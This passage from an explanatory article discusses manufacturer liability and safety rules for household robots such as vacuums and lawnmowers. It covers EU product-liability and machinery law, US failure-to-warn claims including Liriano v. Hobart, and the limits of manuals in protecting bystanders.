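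The directive also limits what a manufacturer gains when an owner ignores the manual. Suppose an owner ignores an instruction to fence the lawn, and the mower injures a neighbour's child who wanders onto it. If a court finds the mower defective, the owner's neglect does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the child, because the owner is a third party. If the owner were instead injured by putting a bare foot under the mower, a court could reduce or refuse the owner's compensation. The fencing instruction could still help the manufacturer argue that the mower was not defective.

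Under the directive, contract terms can't remove or limit an injured person's right to compensation. Unitree tells buyers of its robot dogs that by using the product they accept all its terms, including responsibility for "all consequences". Legit has similar wording for the humanoids. Such terms may still persuade an injured person not to claim.

Owners may also be able to claim for damaged belongings, although not for the defective robot itself. Such a claim would go further than iRobot's pet-waste guarantee, which doesn't cover carpets. The owner would still have to show that the robot was defective, and a vacuum that occasionally fails to detect pet waste may not count as defective.

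The machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It probably won't cover most robot vacuums, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the Union's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. For the machines it does cover, the European Union requires several things that bear on manuals:

- Manufacturers may publish the instructions digitally, but must supply essential safety information on paper if non-professionals are likely to use the machine.
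- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, much as Tapo's customers can test a cliff sensor.
- Sales material must not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

The regulation also prohibits a control system with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". This comes close to legally requiring an operating envelope, and it applies to the machine's design as well as to its owner.

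EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 2026 amends the regulation and moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add these requirements to the machinery regulation. They could affect a mower that relies on a camera to detect people. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* describes a position that would also change the rules on paper instructions, by allowing digital safety information for products that only professionals use.

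### American claims and the missing guard

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A person injured by a robot can usually bring two kinds of claim about its design and instructions. In a design-defect claim, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In a failure-to-warn claim, they ask whether the manufacturer adequately warned of a foreseeable danger that was not obvious. A manufacturer that gave an adequate warning may still be liable for a defective design.

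Liriano v. Hobart Corp. concerned a predictable misuse, running a machine without its safety guard. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old grocery worker, lost a hand in a commercial meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but someone at the store had removed it, and the machine carried no warning against running it without one. In 1998, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about such a danger even when the alteration rules out a design-defect claim.

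A robot vacuum with a taped-over cliff sensor resembles the grinder with its guard missing. Honig and colleagues found public reviews, written by 2020, in which owners described covering the sensors with tape, so a manufacturer would struggle to call this unforeseeable. Under the New York approach, the manufacturer might at least have to warn that a robot with covered sensors can fall downstairs onto someone. The European machinery regulation goes further for machines within its scope and requires that their design prevent dangerous abnormal use. For a robot vacuum, that could mean cliff sensors that handle dark carpets well enough that owners have no reason to cover them.

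### People who never read the manual

Visitors, children and animals are often the ones a robot puts at risk, and they don't read manuals. A warning in the box could have reached the woman in the Changwon accident, who had started the vacuum that caught her hair, but not the boy at the amusement park. LawnMaster requires signs around a mower in a public area, with instructions for bystanders to keep away and supervise children. These signs can help parents, but they don't protect a toddler who has run ahead or an animal such as a hedgehog.

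Manufacturers can fairly reply that no design removes every risk. A mower needs a blade, and a sensor good enough to detect every child and animal might make it too expensive for someone with a fenced lawn and no children. That owner can instead buy a simpler machine that comes with a warning. Some dangers arise only when a person does something the machine can't prevent, such as changing a blade.

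This reply is strongest when the person reading the warning is also the person in danger. LawnMaster tells owners to wear heavy gloves when they handle the blades. Owners have a reason to comply, can see the danger, and need to follow the instruction for only a few minutes at a time. The instruction "Never use the mower when children are in the cutting area" requires the owner to protect someone else continuously for hours, so the owner needs a fence or a mower that can detect children.
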